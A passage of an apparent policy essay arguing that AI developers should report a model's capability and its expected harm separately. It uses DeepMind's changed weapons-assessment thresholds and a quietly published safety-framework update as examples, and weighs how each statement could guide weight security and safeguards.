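Developers could also report a model's capability and its expected harm separately. The capability statement would compare the new model with a fixed older one on the same participants, for example "40% more persuasive than our 2026 model". General audience drift largely cancels out of that comparison, unless people have grown tired of the older model's style in particular. The harm statement would cover how many people the developer expects the model to reach, who is most at risk, and which public defences the developer is counting on.

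DeepMind's weapons assessments show why this would be useful. In 2025 DeepMind began to assess expected harm more directly, after previously concentrating on capability. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons under the old rules. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the new rules, although it did notably better than Deep Think on a molecular cloning test. DeepMind considers the new rules a better match for real harm, and it kept its safeguards. But someone who read only that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold might have concluded that it was less capable than Deep Think.

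Changes to safety frameworks can also be easy to overlook. The latest version of Google DeepMind's framework was the company's only update to it without a press release, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. If a developer raises a persuasion threshold because the public has adapted, it should publish the old and new values and the evidence for the change.

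Separate statements of capability and harm would leave developers with a harder decision when the two disagree. A model might be far more capable than its predecessor and still seem harmless because people have become careful. Its developer would have a commercial reason to rely on the harm estimate, which is the less certain of the two. One solution would be for the developer to use the capability statement to decide how well to guard the weights and whether to release them, since nobody can reverse a leak, and to use the harm estimate for safeguards that it can restore within days. Some models would then stay closed to outside researchers and small companies even if the public could have coped with them.
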